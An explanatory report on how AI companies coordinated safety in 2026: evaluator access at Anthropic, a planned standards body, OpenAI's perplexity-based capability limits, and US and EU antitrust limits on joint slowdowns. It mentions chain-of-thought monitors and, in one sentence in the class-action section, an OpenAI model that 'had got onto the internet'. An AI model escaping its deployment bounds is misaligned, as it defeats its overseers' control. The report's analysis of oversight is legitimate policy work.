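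Other leaders endorsed different parts of this. Altman supported both giving evaluators access and slowing down, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing the slowdown, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Later in September, the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. That promise is looser than Amodei's first step because auditors might get much less access than an employee has. As of late November, there were still only proposals for the second step.

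### What has become of the evaluators

Anthropic began to carry out its promise about a month after making it. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people. They have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

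The publication terms had been harder to settle. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

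Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level for now and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

The redaction rule soon limited what METR could publish. On 5 November METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement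 about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, because publishing a better way to automate research would intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow. Bank supervisors handle a similar problem by keeping what they read confidential. But unlike METR, which can only publish, they can also order a bank to change its behaviour, so the public does not have to rely on published findings alone.

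Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal reviews and training records. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. He still prefers six people to none, and regards the arrangement as a pilot.

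Accenture's role as an evaluator of Anthropic raises doubts about the consulting firm's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a developer with which they have other significant business. Accenture's AI specialists may do careful work, but the firm would have a lot to lose by offending Anthropic.

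OpenAI has made the same promise to bring in outside experts, but there is less public evidence that it has followed through. Its latest statement on common limits, from 30 November, lists its September pause and some newly published data as steps it has taken, but does not mention embedded evaluators.

### A private regulator for AI

Evaluators need standards, and three companies want to create a body to write them. Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the organisation could hire first-rate researchers and afford the compute for large tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

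Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, and they decided to go ahead without it.

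The model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, member-funded body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms, and fines, suspends or expels those that break them. In 2021, for example, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and other failures.

FINRA can do this because a public agency backs it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

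An AI body without such an agency would have less power over its members than FINRA has. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public, whereas an AI company that left the Standards Authority would keep its chips, models and customers. Because a member could resign instead of paying a fine, the Authority could not collect more than membership was worth to that member. In the two-company example, a company gained 1 point by breaking the agreement, so membership would have to be worth more than 1 point for even a fine that was certain to be imposed to deter it.

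Membership might become that valuable if insurers refused to cover uncertified developers, or if banks or hospitals refused to buy from them. Governments could also make certification a condition of public contracts without running the Authority themselves. None of this has been arranged, and Stan reports that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

Without a public agency, there would also be nobody to reject a bad rule. The founders could choose standards they already meet, or expensive tests that only they can afford. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with them, which gives him his own reasons to object, but he accepts that AI needs guardrails and asks who gets to write them. For brokers, the SEC provides a check by publishing most of FINRA's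 proposed rules for comment and rejecting some.

Reports differ slightly on the plan's progress. In mid-September, The Straits Times described companies exploring an idea. By the end of the month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were pushing ahead and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Until they announce a launch, the Authority is best treated as a plan.

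### Agreeing on a limit

A common standard lets every company build any model that passes the tests, while an agreed limit would forbid some models altogether, at least for a time.

Alaga and Schuett propose coordinated pausing as one way for AI companies to govern development together. When a model fails a test, its developer warns the others, and all of them pause related work until they have understood the danger and added suitable safeguards. Developers could promise this informally, sign a contract, hire the same auditor or have a regulator require it. But a developer that finds a dangerous capability has to halt its own work and tell its rivals what is now possible, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly.

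Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different trigger on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by a number they can all track, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. Further limits would follow. His example of an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

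Pachocki thinks there is little time. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when one of them suddenly began to produce important results. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as early as 2027. AI would also help with safety research, but he doubts it would help enough to make it safe to use such advances fully.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

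So far, the proposal amounts to an invitation to negotiate, and neither essay gives a number. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. Altman and Brockman concede that applying such standards will always take some judgement, but they do not suggest who should exercise it.

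### What perplexity measures

Before a language model can answer questions, its developer trains it to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is the same score the model would get if it chose among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

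OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 0 for that perfect model. The third column below assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice for this measure.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
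| A model tested on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki's main argument for using perplexity as a measure is that a few percentage points separate a chatbot from a system that does original mathematics. Ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, but perplexity has tracked progress from one generation to the next. It may also give warning of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

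Perplexity also has an advantage over compute, the measure used in the treaty proposals. Better training methods gradually weaken a compute limit, but a perplexity limit would account for them because it measures the result of training. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, makes this point in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

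### Why it might fail as a common yardstick

Two companies can get different scores for the same skill because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose company A splits a passage of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8. Company B splits it into 200 longer tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both total 200 for the whole passage (250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0), so the models predict it equally well. But if the limit barred scores below 0.9, A would have to stop and B could carry on. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring per byte instead, which would give both companies a score of 0.2.

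The choice of test text is harder to fix. OpenAI's published numbers measure how well its models predict OpenAI's internal code. A rival would need the code to run that test, and could then train on it. Microsoft had special access and uses the same tokens as OpenAI, so it could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Companies without that access would need a new test, perhaps one that an outside body keeps secret from all of them.

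A limit would also change companies' incentives. At present, they all want a low score, but a company close to the limit would want a higher one, and could get it by leaving out training text that resembles the test. Embedded evaluators would therefore have to check the training data as well as the result.

The most serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pre-training. Pachocki admits that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI's answer is to combine perplexity with other evaluations, but those bring back the problem of knowing what to test for.

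Nobody knows where to put the limit either. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Some text is impossible to predict, so the score can't fall to 0, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger jumps in intelligence as the score nears its minimum. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals of the score would allow a bigger jump in intelligence each time.

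The number is still useful despite these problems, but it would work better as an alarm than as a measure of safety. A company whose next model is about to reach a new level could be required to call in evaluators and restrict internal use before continuing, even if the level was chosen roughly. Each company could also be held to its own past scores, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing one company with another.

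Publishing the scores could also make developers less careful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take less care when they know how capable their rivals are, and perplexity reveals this. Pachocki acknowledges that the data give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. If developers publish their scores but never agree on a limit, they may make the race closer. If they do agree, the scores would help with a problem that Altman and Brockman describe, which is that developers make costly safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. In the milder version of the two-company game, where each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, knowing that the other follows comparable standards is most of what each needs to slow down.

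Microsoft published its score soon after OpenAI did, but Anthropic has not. thezvi thinks securities law may be part of the reason, because Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and must be careful about what it discloses until 14 December.

### Merging efforts

The most a company could give up is its attempt to build advanced AI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it made a conditional promise in its Charter of April 2018. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

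OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met these conditions, and it could always judge that the rival's values fell short or that its chance of success was below even. The Charter also does not define assistance, which could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI made the promise when it was a small non-profit laboratory, and it now has investors who bought a share of the company expecting it to win.

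OpenAI has never announced that the clause applied to anyone. Its leaders, Altman and Brockman, now want an industry in which many companies can succeed under shared limits. That change of mind is defensible, since a single combined project would have nobody to check it, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to step aside.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a merger between two of the five teams in the earlier example would lower the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%. If just two teams remained and they merged, the chance would fall from 50% to zero, because nobody would be left to race. A merger therefore helps most between the last serious competitors, who also have the most to lose by merging.

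AI companies may have come closest to governing development together in November 2023. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO, it approached Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies, Reuters reported at the time. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days.

### What companies can do better than governments

Companies know things about their systems that outsiders learn late, if at all. OpenAI had tracked perplexity for years before it published the figures, and METR's best evidence about automated research came from inside Anthropic. Without this information, officials writing a capability limit would be guessing. They could legally require companies to disclose it, but they would still need people who understand it, and most of those people work for the companies.

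Agreements between companies can also start quickly. Anthropic had METR's team working 33 days after Amodei's essay, while the framework Guterres wants from governments would take about a year even on his own timetable. A company standard would also be easier to correct. If developers found a perplexity limit was easy to evade, they could change it at their next meeting.

The best argument for governance by companies is that they control training directly. A company knows what its models are doing, even when inspectors could tell only that its chips are in use, and it can order its staff not to let AI systems redesign their successors. It can do this even for internal models that no customer or regulator has seen. Governments will probably need the companies' cooperation here even if they pass strict laws.

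### Where a pact between companies is weak

Companies also have the most to gain from bad rules. They might agree to share information about attacks, which helps them all, and put off any limit that would cost them money. They have made the most progress on the least expensive kinds of cooperation, which fits this suspicion, but a simpler explanation is that hard agreements take longer. Self-regulation had mixed results in earlier industries. According to Stan, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates says it is not enough for AI.

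The lack of any sanction is more damaging because it would matter even if every company meant well. A company that has promised to slow down may later need to raise money, or may learn that a competitor is about to release something better. According to thezvi, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The warning is sensible legal caution, and Anthropic later delayed a model anyway, but investors who read it learn that the company has not bound itself to anything.

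Altman, Brockman and Amodei do not claim that companies can govern AI development alone. Altman and Brockman write in their essay that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. On the day it came out, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

Some companies stay out of these schemes. Only three companies are planning the Standards Authority, and only two have published comparable perplexity scores. Meta's chief executive opposes a slowdown, and no Chinese developer belongs to any of the schemes. Members could protect themselves with an escape clause that releases them if an outsider gets too close to catching up with them. This would make joining much safer, but it would also let a single determined outsider end the agreement for everyone.

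## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

An agreement among AI companies to slow down might be illegal in the United States, even if every company joined and kept it. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, forbids companies to weaken competition in ways that harm their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American rule on agreements, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

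Section 1 applies only when at least two parties agree, so it doesn't prohibit the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each made alone. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that each company can choose to pace its own models for safety.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or "per se". Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". They look at what the agreement restricts and why the companies made it, then weigh its harm to competition against its benefits.

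Good motives protect companies less under antitrust law than one might expect. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might well have improved the defense their clients received, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

A Supreme Court case from 1978 is closer to the AI companies' situation, because the defendant made nearly the same argument that supporters of pacing make about AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that engineers who bid low would cut corners and build dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence even under the rule of reason. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

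The government can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes, and customers can sue for three times what they lost. Suppose two AI companies had 10 million American subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month, and agreed to delay their new models for six months. The subscribers would pay $1.2 billion over that time. If a jury decided that the delay had made the service worth 10% less, the subscribers' loss would be $120 million, and either company could have to pay the full award of $360 million.

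### A warning, a test and a delay

An agreement to warn each other about safety flaws is the easiest to defend. If company A finds a way to bypass chatbots' safeguards and warns company B, both can fix the flaw and still compete on everything else, and customers get safer products. The warning would become legally risky only if A added something B didn't need to know, such as the release date of its next model.

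If A and B adopted a common test for dangerous hacking abilities, a court would probably judge this by its effects too. Common standards often help customers compare products, and each company would remain free to decide what to do about a bad result. But companies can use a safety standard against a rival. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. They won by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in 1988. Companies that adopted an AI test only the richest developers could afford would risk a similar lawsuit.

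A promise not to release any model that fails the test would be riskier, because it limits what the companies may sell. They could still defend it as a product standard if the test measured a real danger and any developer could take it on fair terms.

Finally, suppose A and B agree to delay all their new models by six months. This is the hardest of the three agreements to defend because its purpose is delay. Customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would have to worry about the other getting ahead in the meantime. A court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output and condemn it without hearing any evidence about safety. If the court did weigh the effects, the companies would still have to overcome the precedent set by the engineers' case.

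Competitors that agreed to delay releasing new AI models for six months would have two reasonable arguments. One is that a model that doesn't break into other people's computers is a better product, so the delay improves what customers buy. The other is that the delay is a necessary part of a genuine joint project. If the companies were building a monitoring tool together, for example, they might agree not to release models that the tool could not yet monitor. Courts are more tolerant of a restriction that a useful collaboration depends on. Neither argument fits a blanket delay well, since some of the delayed models might be harmless and the six months might be unrelated to how long the safety work takes.

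Holland & Knight advise companies to think about wording, because a court would view a promise to slow down together differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. This is sound legal advice, but the second promise would not solve the companies' dilemma, because each would still have to worry that the other was racing.

### The class action of September 2026

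The question reached a court within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

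The plaintiffs allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make those subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is public. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace its start to July and the statement about "intense competitive pressure".

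The July statement is weak evidence. Employees wrote and signed it to ask the US government for help, although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The statements of 12 September are more useful to them because the chief executives of rival companies publicly endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another. But it isn't clear what they agreed to do. Amodei's essay proposed that companies negotiate limits, but it named no date or figure that a company could have accepted by posting a message of support. Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* describes a different case, in which publishers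 said Google had an unwritten deal to send them readers in exchange for their content. The judge dismissed the claim because "an expectation is not an agreement". That dispute concerned a deal between a company and its suppliers, so it doesn't settle this one, but the AI companies will probably make a similar argument.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement harmed them. OpenAI can say that it paused training in September because a model had got onto the internet. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain because no accident caused it, and the plaintiffs could present it as Anthropic carrying out the agreement. Anthropic would probably answer that it acted alone. Its warning to investors that the call for pacing did not describe its own release plans would support that answer.

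The plaintiffs agree that AI needs to slow down for safety, according to Tom's Hardware, but they object to rivals making that decision among themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law doesn't let competitors decide together "that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

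So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its dispute to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December there were no reports of a ruling on whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

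In November four non-profit groups sued the same companies and Meta for the opposite reason. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups want a California state court to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. Although the other lawsuit alleges that the companies slowed down together, they could obey both courts, because a company that stops on a judge's orders has not made an agreement with its rivals.

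### Who wants an exemption

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies or at least make them possible, with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

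Companies have good reason to want certainty about whether an agreement to slow down is legal. A slowdown would cost them money even if it were legal, and the risk of triple damages adds to that cost. In the two-company example, a penalty for racing made it rational to slow down, but antitrust law can do the reverse by penalising the agreement to slow down. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so the version of coordinated pausing that relies on a contract between developers might bind nobody.

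Most officials who have spoken about an antitrust exemption doubt that companies need one. Mondaq collects their views. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggests that existing law leaves room for safety work and says any frontier lab with a concern can have a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, says antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, argues that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use both to keep rivals out.

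Woodward and Kanter are right about the warning and probably right about the common test. Neither has said that a joint six-month delay would be legal, and Mondaq's analysis treats a coordinated slowdown as much riskier than sharing information about threats. Kanter's view that companies can make safe products separately assumes that competition doesn't force them to cut corners, which is disputed. The laws Khan cites give companies a reason to be careful, but many of them make a company pay only after its product has hurt somebody, which would be little use after a catastrophe.

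Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable because the companies asking for the exemption lead the market. A joint slowdown that also bound their smaller competitors would help them stay ahead. The suspicion applies less to a slowdown that binds only the leaders, since it would give everyone else time to catch up.

Lawyers outside government disagree less than the public debate suggests. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver implies. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, consulted antitrust experts of varied politics, whom it doesn't name. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive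 standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting officials trade competition against safety at all, arguing that they have no expertise in such decisions and would soon face requests to make exceptions for other good causes.

Some critics want public authorities to supervise any slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership. One of the Chamber's experts would prefer that the government regulate AI before any harm occurs, because the major developers have shown that they lack the incentive to keep it safe. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. His vote matters more than most experts' opinions because only Congress can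 create a new exemption.

### The legal routes

A company that wants legal protection has several options, which differ mainly in whether customers could still sue.

| Route | Protection against customers' lawsuits | Would it cover a six-month delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | None | Only if the Justice Department agreed not to sue |
| Guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement | None, though a court may find it persuasive | Probably not |
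| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Smaller damages | Almost certainly not |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence | Possibly, if the government sponsored it |
| New statute | As much as Congress grants | Yes, if Congress says so |

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 with an open invitation to apply. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, see both the value and the limits of such letters in these two events. A letter that lasts 39 years is still useful to a company planning a six-month delay.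 But the next administration could withdraw that company's letter much sooner, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

The 2014 cybersecurity statement by the Justice Department and the FTC is general guidance that anyone can rely on. It says that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by properly sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against one. It does not cover prices, output or business plans. Woodward has alluded to it as a model, and Mondaq reports that his department is considering updated guidance. A similar statement about AI would protect a company that warns a rival about a flaw, and might reassure companies that want a common test. However, a release date is close to the kind of business plan that the 2014 statement leaves out.

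The National Cooperative Research and Production Act sounds more promising because it protects joint research, but the protection generally doesn't extend to agreements that restrict the partners' other research, which is what a slowdown does. Congress passed it in 1984 as the National Cooperative Research Act and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the Act, courts must judge joint research by its effects, and if the partners notify the government in time, customers can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example, that would cut the award from $360 million to $120 million. Holland & Knight call the protection from existing laws only partial. A 2004 amendment also covers organisations that set standards, if they are open and balanced and allow appeals. This might help the planned Standards Authority, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in it.

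The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies if it finds a threat to national defence. Companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Lawyers could dispute whether slowing AI down helps national defence, and a president who calls regulation a threat to American leadership would be unlikely to use the Act this way.

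A new statute would be the most reliable route. Congress could limit an exemption to specific safety measures, set an expiry date and require a public official to attend the meetings. The Supreme Court has linked exemption to supervision before. In 1975 it let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions, normally a clear violation, because Congress had put the Securities and Exchange Commission in charge of reviewing them. An AI standards body without a public agency supervising it could not make that argument. The Chamber's experts worry that Congress would write a clumsy law that new technology would soon make outdated. An expiry date would limit this damage, although the companies would then lobby for renewal.

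### What European law adds

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and lists agreements that limit "technical development" as an example. This wording would cover a joint delay even more clearly than the Sherman Act does. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

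In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The three carmakers had the technology to clean it better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission also told them which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the tank's filler neck. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be agreeing to be more careful, but the case shows that agreeing to slow innovation can be illegal in itself.

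European officials may also find it easier to prove their case. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a Commission official's view that regulators need not prove a formal agreement to pursue companies whose pricing software colludes, because coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information is enough. If the same approach applied to AI development, public endorsements followed by similar delays would be riskier in the EU than in California.

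European law is more flexible in one respect. Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies could argue that safety is a kind of progress. They would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualified, and if all the leading developers joined, they would struggle to show that enough competition remained.

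### How far companies can go without governments

Companies can do a lot of what they have promised without anyone's permission. They can pause on their own, warn one another about flaws, develop common tests and give evaluators access. Altman is right that this work can start now, and antitrust law is a poor excuse for not doing it.

Competitors can't agree on a limit without legal risk. Pachocki's proposal for a common ceiling on model capability would move from the second kind of agreement in the earlier examples towards the third, because companies near the ceiling would have to stop while their customers waited for something better. Embedded evaluators could add to the risk. If one group told OpenAI and Anthropic whether the other was keeping to the ceiling, it would give them the assurance they need, but it would also help enforce an agreement that might be illegal. Mayer Brown notes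 that in two recent American cases about pricing software, liability depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about evaluators.

Instead of agreeing to slow down, each company could lawfully announce its own limit and hope that the others follow. Competitors may copy one another's public decisions as long as they decide separately. This might be enough for a slowdown of a few weeks, or if each company is happy to slow down when it sees the other doing so. It would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies could not agree on a penalty for whoever speeds up first.

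Informal approval from officials would not make a joint slowdown lawful either. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and said that government officials had known about it and encouraged them. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, and held that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. The White House Accord, a voluntary document, would therefore not by itself protect a joint slowdown, even with the president's signature.

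The legal obstacles weaken the case for corporate collaboration where it matters most. Its supporters ask governments to remove them, which for a serious slowdown would probably take an act of Congress or a government-sponsored agreement. Companies would still have an advantage in writing the details and revising them quickly. But a Congress willing to permit a slowdown could order one instead. There would then be no agreement between companies to challenge, and the order would also bind Meta, whose chief executive doesn't want to slow down.

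## Private development under agreements with governments

A government can place obligations on AI companies without taking over their work, and it can accept obligations in return. In some proposals based on such bargains, companies build the systems, a government backs or restrains them, and people elsewhere get part of the profits or a say in decisions. Two agreements signed in autumn 2026 are also neither purely international cooperation nor purely corporate collaboration, because the companies that signed them made their promises alongside governments. All these arrangements raise the questions of whom they bind, who checks compliance, and what happens to a party that breaks its promises.

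### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies should develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in them. He sees it as an advantage that the industry is already fairly close to this model, since anyone with savings and a broker can buy shares in Meta or Google's parent company. Bostrom is not highly confident in this view, and offers the model mainly so that people can compare it with bolder plans.

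In one version, several companies compete, much as they do now. In another, a single company, AGI Corp, does all the work. Governments could help it with subsidies, make it harder for rivals to get advanced chips, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those rivals. It could stop at a dangerous moment without worrying that another American company would overtake it. Competing companies would find it harder to stop, but they would keep prices down and limit one another's power. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. Either could be based in any technologically capable country, though he works out the details for the United States.

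AGI Corp might sell several classes of shares. In one illustration, anyone can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each and class C shares a thousand, and the company could reserve both for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. This would give countries a reason to adopt safety rules without the threat of a trade ban.

Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the company will feel less need to beat it. The race model he built with Armstrong and Shulman allows a rough estimate of the effect. With two teams, µ set to 1, full enmity (also 1) and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the chance of disaster was 50%. Bostrom suggests capping any one country's stake at perhaps 20%. If a stake of that size lowered enmity to 0.8, the chance would fall to 37.5%. But this assumes that a fifth of the profits is worth a fifth as much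 as winning the race, and a government that fears American military power cares about much more than dividends. Bostrom concedes that China might continue its own project even if it owned a large share of the American one.

### What the host government promises

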